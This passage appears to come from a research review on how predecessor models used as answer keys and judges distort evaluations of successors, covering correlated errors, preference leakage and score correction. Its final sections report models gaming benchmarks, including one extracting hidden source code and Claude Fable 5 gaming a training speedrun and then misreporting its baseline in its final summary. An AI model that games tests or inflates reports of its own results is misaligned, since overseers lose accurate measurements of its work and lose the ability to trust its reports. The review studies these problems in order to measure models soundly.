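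Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend. If the trend continues, an answer key written by a leading model will share more errors with that model's successors than older keys did with theirs.

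Errors in the official answers could produce some of this pattern. When an official answer is wrong, good models are all marked wrong for giving the right one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this possibility for numerical estimates by 15 small models. The correlation between two models' average errors was between 0.6 and 0.83, depending on the method. The researchers suspected that 5.5 per cent of the official answers were wrong, and removing those questions changed the average error by only about 5 per cent. The problem is more serious for leading models, because they make few real mistakes and wrong official answers therefore account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

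In forecasting, events determine the correct answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among people, but those figures come from separate research. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

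Training on another model's labels gives more encouraging results. Goel and colleagues had small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters label data for models with 7 to 9 billion. Across 15 language tasks, the labellers averaged 79.2 per cent accuracy, and training on their labels raised the larger models' average from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent. The larger models gained less when their mistakes already resembled the labeller's. A successor can therefore avoid many of the errors in its training labels. But if developers also used the older model's labels to mark the final test, they would count many of these improvements as mistakes.

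### Asking several models to write the key

One obvious precaution is to take the majority answer of several models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran the study of nine judges mentioned earlier, using models from seven families. The models had to say how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it, and the majority view of 100 people served as the truth. The number of effective votes is

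9 / (1 + 8 × average correlation of errors) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8 per cent. If each model had kept its own error pattern but the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to 94 per cent, even with access to the correct answers. Many of these items are ambiguous, and people disagree about them too.

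*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for questions with definite answers. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, though, at least one model chose the right answer.

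Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing companies helps so little. If two models accept false claims at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

Two models with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent will both be wrong on 0.5 per cent of items if their errors are independent, and on 5 per cent if the second model's errors all fall within the first's. Pairing models from different families reduces only the correlation between their errors, ρ. The rate expected from independent errors depends only on the models' accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading their verdicts from their internal activity. With one method of reading, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to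 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. This evidence suggests that a developer who wants a better answer key should look for a more accurate model before looking for one from a different family.

The same study includes a partial check that needs no correct answers. An evaluator asks each model about two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, so the rate at which this happens is a minimum for their shared errors. But the check misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as models with a consistent shortcut would often do.

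### Faulty keys in real benchmarks

Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, describe a benchmark of 57,750 engineering questions with reference answers written by GPT-5 Mini. Three other models compared each tested model's answers with these references and scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers address the lack of human-checked answers, arguing first that errors in the references affect all models equally and so "do not distort rankings". Proposition 1 is a counterexample, since the same faulty key raised A's score and lowered B's.

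Naser and colleagues' other arguments are stronger but have the same weak point. Three leading models all scored at least 4 on 68.8 per cent of the questions, and only 1.7 per cent of questions looked suspicious because the leading models scored 3 or less. They treat the 1.7 per cent as an upper limit on false reference answers, but it is one only if leading models did not repeat GPT-5 Mini's mistakes. They also say that the models that wrote, answered and graded the questions share no training pipeline, but OpenAI made the author (GPT-5 Mini), one of the graders (GPT-4.1 Mini) and the top-scoring model (GPT-5).

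The broad ranking is probably still right. GPT-5 averaged 4.48 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.96, and the small models are probably weaker than the model that wrote the key. The key is least reliable for comparing the strongest models.

Written answers also leave a grader some freedom to ignore a bad reference. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave language models a deliberately false solution to use when grading students' physics answers. On curriculum questions, their average error rose from 4–12 per cent of the available marks to 29–60 per cent, and some correct answers got almost nothing. On structured problems, though, the graders still mostly ranked good answers above bad ones. Gemini's correlation with human rankings was 0.845 without a solution and 0.744 with the false one. A false reference considerably lowers the marks for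 correct answers, but it need not reverse their ranking against wrong ones, as a false yes/no key can.

Expert audits show how much faulty answer keys can distort scores. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a re-examination of six benchmarks by physicists. On CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 condensed-matter problems, they repaired 29 problems or their reference solutions and dropped one. With the same grading method, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent after these changes, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 53.5 to 85.2. The gap between them shrank from 7.5 points to 2. Nothing in the study suggests that models wrote these keys, so it is evidence about wrong keys in general.

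On the physics part of another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, the gap between the same two models grew from 0.3 to 3 points in GPT-5.6-Sol's favour after experts removed flawed questions. The experts reviewed only questions on which graders had rejected all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts. Like the one-sided review in the worked example, this removes questions whose faults hurt GPT-5.6-Sol but keeps any whose faults helped it, so the wider gap is weak evidence that GPT-5.6-Sol is better.

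In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) use the reversal to find bad labels. Stronger models should match a correct key more often than weaker models do, but they often match a wrong key less often. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted two curves to the results of 114 models. In one, the chance of matching the key approaches 100 per cent as ability grows, and in the other it approaches zero. They flagged the question for review if the second curve fitted better. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those without a clear best answer, 95 per cent had a wrong label.

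The method flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the questions in a set of school mathematics problems and 4 per cent in the expert-written GPQA Diamond. It flagged 10 per cent in a set of factual questions whose labels came from two language models that had to agree. The sets differ in subject, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models' labels caused the difference. The method flagged 32 per cent in a set built by adding errors to GPT-4o's answers, although people had checked the labels. Land and Bikel also found errors that later benchmarks had copied from earlier ones.

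Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which developers use to score other models' answers, ranks high on the leaderboard of one of these benchmarks. On the questions with suspicious labels, it agreed with the label 78 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark's data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. In either case, part of its high score probably comes from reproducing mistaken labels.

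This method is also vulnerable to errors that models share. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong by combining the outputs of several strong models, although people reviewed the top of the list. A correct label can look wrong if the models all give the same tempting wrong answer, and a wrong label can look correct if they all make the same mistake as the answer key. People can use the list to choose which labels to check, but they still have to establish the correct answers.

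### Correcting the score with a few true labels

Evaluators can remove judge bias without repairing the whole key. They mark a large number of answers with the cheap key, have experts mark a small random sample as well, and use the difference to correct the total. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Dorner and colleagues write the estimate as

estimate = (1/N) Σ proxyᵢ + (1/n) Σ (trueⱼ − proxyⱼ)

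The first term is the model's average score on *N* questions marked with the older model's answer key. The second is the average correction on *n* further questions that experts have also marked. For A, the first term would be about 0.95 and the second about −0.10, which gives 0.85. For B, they would be about 0.85 and +0.10, which gives 0.95.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, because the proxy score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

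average proxy score + average true score − average proxy score = average true score

This holds however bad the answer key is, as long as the experts' sample is drawn at random from the same kind of questions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) confirms that it also holds for any sample size. But evaluators need to measure the correction separately for each model, because applying A's correction to B would make B's score worse.

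A bad key makes the estimate less precise. Its variance is

Var(proxy) / N + Var(true − proxy) / n

Proxy labels are plentiful, so the first part is negligible. The second is small only if the proxy and true scores tend to rise and fall together. If they don't, the correction adds more noise than the proxy labels remove. In the worked example, evaluators who used this formula would need about one and a half times as many expert labels for A, and four times as many for B, as they would if they ignored the predecessor's key.

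A refined version avoids this loss by taking a weighted average of the estimate above and the plain average of the experts' marks. With the best weight, it is never less precise than the experts' marks alone. How much it helps depends on the correlation ρ between proxy and true scores:

value of each expert label ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Even with an unlimited supply of the predecessor's labels, 100 expert labels are equivalent to at most 133 expert labels alone if the correlation is 0.5, and at most 526 if it is 0.9. For A and B, ρ² is about 0.009, so they are equivalent to about 101. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples and right-or-wrong scores.

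*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search engines, where people judge single documents but the score is for a whole list of results.

### The factor-of-two limit

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues covers new models that are at least as good as the judge. If the judge's marks agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5, and each expert label is worth at most two used without the judge. No unbiased method of this kind can therefore cut the number of expert labels by more than half, however many labels the judge supplies. This holds even for a judge that is 99 per cent accurate, if the evaluated model is more accurate still. If the new model is also right wherever the judge is right, as in Proposition 1, each expert label is worth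 at most 1.125, which reduces the number needed by at most one in nine.

The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible value of an expert label for many combinations of judge and evaluated model. The value was below two in every case except when leading models judged Llama-2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 and human experts chose the better of two chatbot replies, the value came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. It was often well below two, especially on MMLU.

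They also looked for ways around the limit. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its definite answers helped a little, but the value stayed below two when Llama-3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects made little difference either. When Claude judged GPT-4, the weaker model, the value exceeded two in only six subjects.

The theorem allows larger savings when judging is easier than doing the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Checking a proof or running a program can be much easier than writing one. An older model can also be useful for evaluating a small, cheap model weaker than itself.

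A sound evaluation of a successor that is better than its predecessor still requires many expert labels. Measuring a score of about 90 per cent to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 3,500. Using the predecessor's labels as well can reduce the number of expert labels to about 1,700 at best, or to about 3,100 if the successor is right wherever the predecessor was.

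## Judges related to the model they score

The model that judges a successor may also have written the successor's training data. Suppose a company trains a successor on example answers written by its older model. The successor picks up the older model's tone, layout and phrasing. The company then uses the older model to compare the successor's answers with a rival's. If the older model favours answers written in its own style, the successor wins some comparisons it should have lost.

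*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named the problem of a judge overrating a student model because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. This is harder to notice than a judge's preference for its own text, because the judge never has to see its own writing.

That simpler preference is well documented. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the real results. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code by unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge, right 97 per cent of the time, so such mistakes were probably rare. Leaderboards can avoid this bias by not letting a model judge itself, but that rule doesn't stop the model from judging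 its students.

### Favouritism or better answers

A student model may also score well because its teacher taught it well. Separating quality from favouritism requires scoring the same answers with a different judge.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a judge's bias towards its own model family can be confused with the quality of that family's answers. Judges from four model families compared answers from the same families, though no judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0 per cent of the available wins, while the other three judges gave them 54.4 per cent. Yi's answers got 49.7 per cent from the Yi judge and 42.1 per cent from the others. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Comparing each judge's scores for its own family with its scores for the other families gives a misleading result, because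 Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The Qwen judge gave the other families' answers an average of 46.0 per cent, so it appears to have a 16-point bias, while the Yi judge appears to have none.

All four families showed such a gap, from 3.4 to 8.4 points. It didn't shrink when the researchers accounted for which answers people had preferred. A bias of this size matters on a close leaderboard. In one version of AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular test of chat models, neighbouring models in the top ten were typically about one point apart.

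### Measuring preference leakage

Li and colleagues applied the same principle to students, models trained on another model's answers. Three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each teacher's answers. They used base models because ready-made chat models might already have learned from one of the teachers. The students then answered the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three teachers judged the answers in pairs.

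Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that student *i* wins when model *j* is the judge, and let W(i, i) be its share when its own teacher judges. The teacher's excess is

excess for i = (W(i, i) − average) / average, where average = (W(i, i) + W(i, j)) / 2

The *preference leakage score* is the mean of the excesses for the two students. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini got these results:

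| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-4o's student averages 45.95 per cent, so its excess is 9.15 / 45.95, or 19.9 per cent. For Gemini's student it is 9.15 / 54.05, or 16.9 per cent. The preference leakage score is the average of the two, 18.4 per cent. Each judge ranked its own student first. Both judges saw the same answers, so better teaching can't explain the difference between their rankings.

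The score is a relative measure, so 18.4 per cent here corresponds to about 9 percentage points on either side of the average. Readers can't tell from it which judge is at fault. If the students were really equal, GPT-4o would be wrong by 5 points and Gemini by 13. When three people compared answers to 100 of the questions, their choices suggested that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

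Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a teacher and judge. The scores below are averages over the two benchmarks:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
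| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

A score near zero means that the two judges largely agree. Both may be fair, or both may have the same bias, in which case replacing one with the other would not reveal it.

Smaller students generally had somewhat higher scores. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the score was 31.8 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 student (0.6 billion parameters) and 25.6 per cent for the largest (14 billion). The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn surface features that recur throughout the data, such as layout. Even the largest students were far smaller than a leading model, and nobody has published the same experiment on a model that large.

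### How close the relation must be

The researchers distinguish three kinds of relation between the model that writes the training data and the judge. They may be the same model, one may have been trained from the other or on its output (*inheritance*), or they may belong to the same family. The tests of these relations all used Mistral-7B students and the GPT and Gemini families:

| Relation between data writer and judge | Preference leakage score |
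|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts in both rounds | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts in the second round | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, GPT-4o wrote the training data for one Mistral model, that model wrote the training data for a second, and GPT-4o judged the second. The bias was nearly as large as when GPT-4o wrote the judged model's training data itself. A developer who checks only who wrote the latest training set would miss this connection.

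The low figure for different series is less conclusive because the judges in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker. A judge that often chooses almost at random will show little favouritism of any kind.

Training sets usually mix several sources. Li and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 examples and had the related model write 10, 30, 50 or 70 per cent of them. People or various other models wrote the rest. The bias rose with the related model's share and had no threshold below which it disappeared.

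The bias depended heavily on the training method. In one variant, the student learned to answer from human-written examples, and the related model only chose the better of two answers for further training. This lowered the bias score from 23.6 to 5.2 per cent. The score was −2.7 per cent when the researchers skipped training and put four of the related model's answers in the student's prompt. Most of the bias therefore seems to come from imitating the related model's text rather than from learning its choices.

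Evidence from public leaderboards is weaker. AlpacaEval 2.0, which used a GPT-4 model as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did, where people vote. The Vicuna models had been trained on GPT output. But three small models are too few to support a conclusion, and the two leaderboards differ in other ways.

### What the judge responds to

The bias was weakest on mathematics questions, which have a definite answer, and stronger on writing and on programming, where the judges compared the code by reading it. It was also stronger when a judge's explanation was about fairness than when it was about completeness.

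The judges favoured their own students' answers but did not seem able to recognise them. When the researchers asked them to identify their own students' work, they were right 41 to 53 per cent of the time on single answers and 30 to 52 per cent on pairs, where guessing would give 50. A small BERT model trained for the purpose could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time. The answers therefore contain traces of the teacher, and a judge can apparently respond to these without being able to identify their source.

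Some of those traces are stylistic. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. For the students of GPT and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5 per cent to 9.0 without the original style, 9.8 without the formatting and 11.2 without the wording. For the students of Llama and Gemini, it fell less, from 18.8 to no lower than 14.5.

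Familiarity may be the more general cause of this preference. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability to each token of an answer from their own model family as to each token of an answer from another family. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured family preference by 61 per cent. This is a statistical association, and some preference remained. But familiarity would explain why a student model benefits when its teacher is the judge, because training on the teacher's text makes the student write text to which the teacher assigns a higher probability.

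If a model has learned to get higher scores from judges by using confident padding or a neat layout, its successor is likely to copy those features. When the earlier model is the judge, it is likely to score them highly. No experiment has tested that combination directly.

### When a model also writes the test

A company can go further and have the older model write the questions as well. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo), all three translated them into English, and the model that had written the texts marked the translations. The researchers turned the marks into rankings and calculated

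self-bias = a model's rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

A negative number means a model ranks itself higher than the others rank it. To separate the two sources of bias, the researchers also had an independent program score translations of the models' texts, and had the models score translations of human-written texts.

| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
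|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Marks the translations only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Claude's −0.55 is large for a ranking with only three places. Each of the three models came first on its own test, on average over the four languages.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. The table only partly supports this. Writing and marking together was worse than writing alone for every model, but no worse than marking alone for Gemini and GPT-4.1. The rows can't simply be added up, because the marking test used different texts.

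The bias from writing the texts is the less obvious of the two, since the marker was independent. In languages they handle poorly, the models reuse a few patterns of their own. Heavy repetition appeared in 22.3 per cent of Gemini's texts, 5.8 per cent of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Gemini cleaned up its own repetitive texts in translation somewhat better than the other two models did. When the models also had to supply a reference translation, they wrote texts that were easier for them to translate.

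When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the self-bias never exceeded 0.15 and had no consistent direction. On English chat questions, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, though GPT-4.1 still favoured itself by about 0.2. A test that a model writes in a language or subject it knows well is therefore less suspect. All three models ranked three weaker open models in the same order on Bemba texts, so the bias matters most when comparing models of similar ability.

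Choosing the 50 most varied of the 200 texts reduced the bias from having the model write them. But when the model also marked the answers, its self-bias was still −0.25 for Gemini, −0.27 for GPT-4.1 and −0.60 for Claude. A successor trained on the older model's text would plausibly share its peculiar patterns and some of this advantage, but that is an inference, since the study included no student models.

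### Judges that grow out of date

Some developers fine-tune small models to act as judges, which can become less accurate as the models they judge improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters to pick the correct answer to a competition mathematics problem from two written by the same model. One version of each judge learned from the answers of older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 and Qwen2, and another from those of newer, stronger models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5.

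The researchers trained each judge by three methods, which gives nine comparisons:

| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on old answers: new answers instead of old | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| New answers: judge trained on new answers instead of old | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Old answers: judge trained on new answers instead of old | −3.3 to +2.1 |

In eight of the nine cases, the judges trained on new answers did better on new answers than on old ones, so the new answers were not harder in themselves. The loss in the first row therefore can't be explained only by strong models making subtler mistakes that any judge would find harder to spot. The older training data must account for much of it.

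A company that trained a judge on its predecessor's answers should retrain it before judging the successor. Retraining has little downside, since the retrained judges remained nearly as good on old answers. Training an existing judge further on new answers also worked. In tests of one training method, it reduced the loss on new answers from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points.

In 17 of 18 cases, judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points. These accuracy results don't show whether an outdated judge favours the predecessor or the successor, because both answers in each pair came from the same model.

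### Replacing the judge

Judges give lower scores to more distantly related models, which suggests that using an unrelated judge helps. But it is hard to know which judges are unrelated. Pombal and colleagues point out that most models probably share some ancestry through distillation or similar training data, and that there is no agreed way to measure it. Goel and colleagues compared 9 judges with 39 models on questions with known answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, so a judge from a different developer may still be biased. Before choosing a judge, a developer can compare each candidate judge's mistakes with those of the models being scored. The developer can also repeat the evaluation with a second judge to see whether the winner changes.

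Favouritism also varies between judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent evidence of leakage. The researchers trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using 1,000 to 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude's writing, its scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as Claude's influence on the models grew. On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, its relative scores rose by 0.109 for one model and fell by 0.053 for the other. None of the seven measures showed a clear shift in the expected direction for both models.

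This is encouraging but weak evidence. Even the smallest training set came entirely from Claude, so a bias already complete after 1,000 examples would not have shown up. The judges also marked each answer separately. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with separate marking than when a judge had to choose between two answers, the method Li and colleagues used to test their students. Separate marking may therefore be a useful precaution.

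*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that detailed marking criteria only slightly reduced judges' bias toward their own answers. Eight judges ranked their own answers about 1.3 places too high with no explicit criteria and about 1.2 places too high with five.

### Adding judges, and checking with people

A panel of judges dilutes one judge's favouritism. If GPT-4o favours its student by 9 points and four other judges are fair, the average favours the student by less than 2 points, though in practice the others may not be fair. Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families by majority vote, which reduced self-preference without removing it.

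Because judges share errors, a panel is also less independent than its size suggests. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, 21 judge set-ups were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still outperformed each individual judge. In Kohli's panel, the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, so even a unanimous verdict needs an outside check.

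Li and colleagues compared several corrections on answers that people had already judged. They measured how far GPT-4's mistakes leaned towards the side it was expected to favour:

| Correction | Lean, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One overall adjustment, estimated from a separate sample | 20.7 |
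| Adjustments estimated from similar cases | 7.3 |

Rewriting the answers had reduced the leakage score, but paraphrasing did not help here, so developers shouldn't rely on it. Only the adjustment that varied by kind of case made a large difference. Human checks should therefore cover each kind of question in the test, so the evaluator can use them to correct the judge's totals, as with a faulty answer key.

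A handful of human checks is not enough. A win rate based on 100 human comparisons has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. This is precise enough to detect the 18-point disagreement between GPT-4o and Gemini, but confirming a two-point lead, 51 per cent to 49, would take about 9,600 comparisons. People also disagree most about the open-ended answers that developers use judges to score. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained annotators gave the same verdict on only 266 of 400 pairs.

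## Improvement measured against an older model

Companies usually present a new model by how far it improves on the previous one. That difference can mislead even when the answer key is sound and the judge is unrelated to either model, because it contains the inflation in both scores:

reported gain = true gain + successor's inflation − predecessor's inflation

To see why, write each recorded score as a true score plus inflation, then subtract. Suppose a predecessor truly solves 60 of 100 coding tasks and games another 15, so the company has it on record at 75. Here are three possible successors:

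| Successor | True score | Recorded score | True gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70 | 70 | +10 | −5 |
| Equally able, games 15 tasks | 70 | 85 | +10 | +10 |
| Less able, games 18 tasks | 62 | 80 | +2 | +5 |

The honest successor solves ten more tasks than its predecessor but appears to have got worse. The successor that games 15 tasks shows the correct gain, although its recorded score and the predecessor's are both 15 points too high.

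If the company has to choose between the honest successor, which scores 70, and the less able one, which scores 80, it will pick the less able one and lose eight solved tasks. The company will choose a gaming model whenever the model's extra inflation exceeds the honest model's lead in true score. The predecessor's score doesn't affect that choice, since the company subtracts the same 75 from both, but it can affect whether the company releases either model. If a new model must beat the old score, an honest successor needs a true gain of more than 15 points, while a successor whose score is inflated by 15 needs only to be slightly better than the predecessor.

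One might expect inflation to cancel if both models have the same habits, but a model that games only when it is stuck has fewer occasions to do so as it improves. If a model truly solves a share *b* of the tasks and games a share *g* of the rest, then

recorded score = b + g(1 − b)

reported gain = (1 − g) × true gain

The predecessor games 15 of the 40 tasks it can't solve, so *g* is 0.375. A successor with the same rate and a true score of 70 would game about 11 of its 30 unsolved tasks and score about 81. Its reported gain would be 6 points instead of 10. For its score to be inflated by 15 points, as in the table, it would have to game half of the tasks it can't solve, a higher rate than its predecessor's.

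The Qwen Team's figures for its coding models, mentioned earlier, show how large the effect can be. If the rates of clean solutions and gamed passes add up to the recorded score, the team's measures against gaming lowered that score from 68.8 to 61.1 per cent while the true score rose by 20 points.

### Auditing both models

Correcting only one of the two scores can make the comparison less accurate. Suppose gaming inflates both models' scores by 15 points, and an auditor corrects only the new model's. Its score falls from 85 to 70 while the predecessor's stays at 75, so a correct gain of 10 points becomes an apparent loss of 5. Correcting only the predecessor's score would produce an apparent gain of 25.

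This can easily happen when evaluators get better at spotting gaming between one model and the next. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR says its measurement of the model's ability depends heavily on how it detects and treats such attempts.

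A model's score depends on how the evaluator counts gamed tasks. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, games 15 and fails 25, it scores 75 per cent when gamed tasks count as passes, 60 per cent when they count as failures, and about 71 per cent (60 of 85) when they are left out. An evaluator who counts them as failures for the old model and as passes for the new one could report a gain of 15 points even if the two models perform identically.

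Re-marking the predecessor's stored answers under the new rule removes most of this problem. But a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it, as some of the models trained on arithmetic puzzles could have. If the predecessor could have solved 5 of its 15 gamed tasks honestly, re-marking gives it a score of 60 when its real ability is 65, which overstates the successor's improvement. It is better to close the loophole and run both models again. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so both models should get the same instructions.

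### Speed-ups and other ratios

For tasks such as making a program faster, evaluators usually divide the old time by the new one. Suppose a successor writes a program that runs in 50 seconds:

| Baseline | Baseline time | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| A good program, honestly timed | 100 seconds | 2 times |
| A weak program, honestly timed | 200 seconds | 4 times |
| The good program, falsely recorded | 40 seconds | 0.8 times |

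A weak baseline makes every successor look better than it is, while a baseline inflated by gaming makes real progress look like a step backwards. A gamed record may even be impossible to beat honestly. If the record is 40 seconds and no correct program can run in under 45, only another gamed entry can beat it.

Errors in a ratio multiply:

reported speed-up = true speed-up × (recorded old time / true old time) × (true new time / recorded new time)

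The speed-up is a ratio of two running times, so timing errors cancel when both times are wrong by the same proportion, but not when they are wrong by the same number of seconds. If two programs take 100 and 50 seconds, the speed-up is 2. If a loophole lets both programs hide 20 seconds of preparation from the clock, the measured times fall to 80 and 30 seconds and the speed-up rises to about 2.7.

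*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test by the research group Fulcrum that had several of these problems at once. AI agents had to reduce the time it took to train a small network to recognise images with 94 per cent accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 started from the record program, which took 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could not improve on that program, so the testers gave them an older one that took 2.59 seconds.

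By the timing used during the runs, Fable 5 improved on its starting point by 22.0 per cent, Opus 4.8 by 22.9 and GPT-5.5 by 23.4. The percentages are similar, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started from an older program that took 2.59 seconds, so their improvements brought them to about 2.0 seconds, roughly where Fable 5 began. The testers had also lengthened the older program's training so that it would reliably reach the required accuracy, and most of the two older models' gains came from shortening that training.

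Fable 5's figure was wrong for a different reason, which is that parts of its best program gamed the test. Fulcrum removed those parts, ran the program 200 times and measured 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6 per cent. The timing method also changed, so gaming doesn't account for the whole drop from 22.0 to 7.6 per cent. According to the testers, preparing the data before the clock started would have brought the time down to 1.766 seconds, and selecting faster machines would have brought it to 1.726.

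If the testers had accepted 1.726 seconds as the record, a later model that reached 1.75 seconds without gaming the test would have appeared to fail, even though it had improved on 1.828 seconds by about 4 per cent.

Models can also misreport the baseline. In another run, Fable 5's final report described an improvement from a baseline of about 12 seconds to 1.88 seconds, a speed-up of more than six times. The run had started at about 2.17 seconds, so the recorded speed-up was only about 1.15 times, and Fulcrum judged that even this came essentially from finding a fast machine. A developer who took the baseline from the model's summary would have overstated the speed-up by a factor of more than five.

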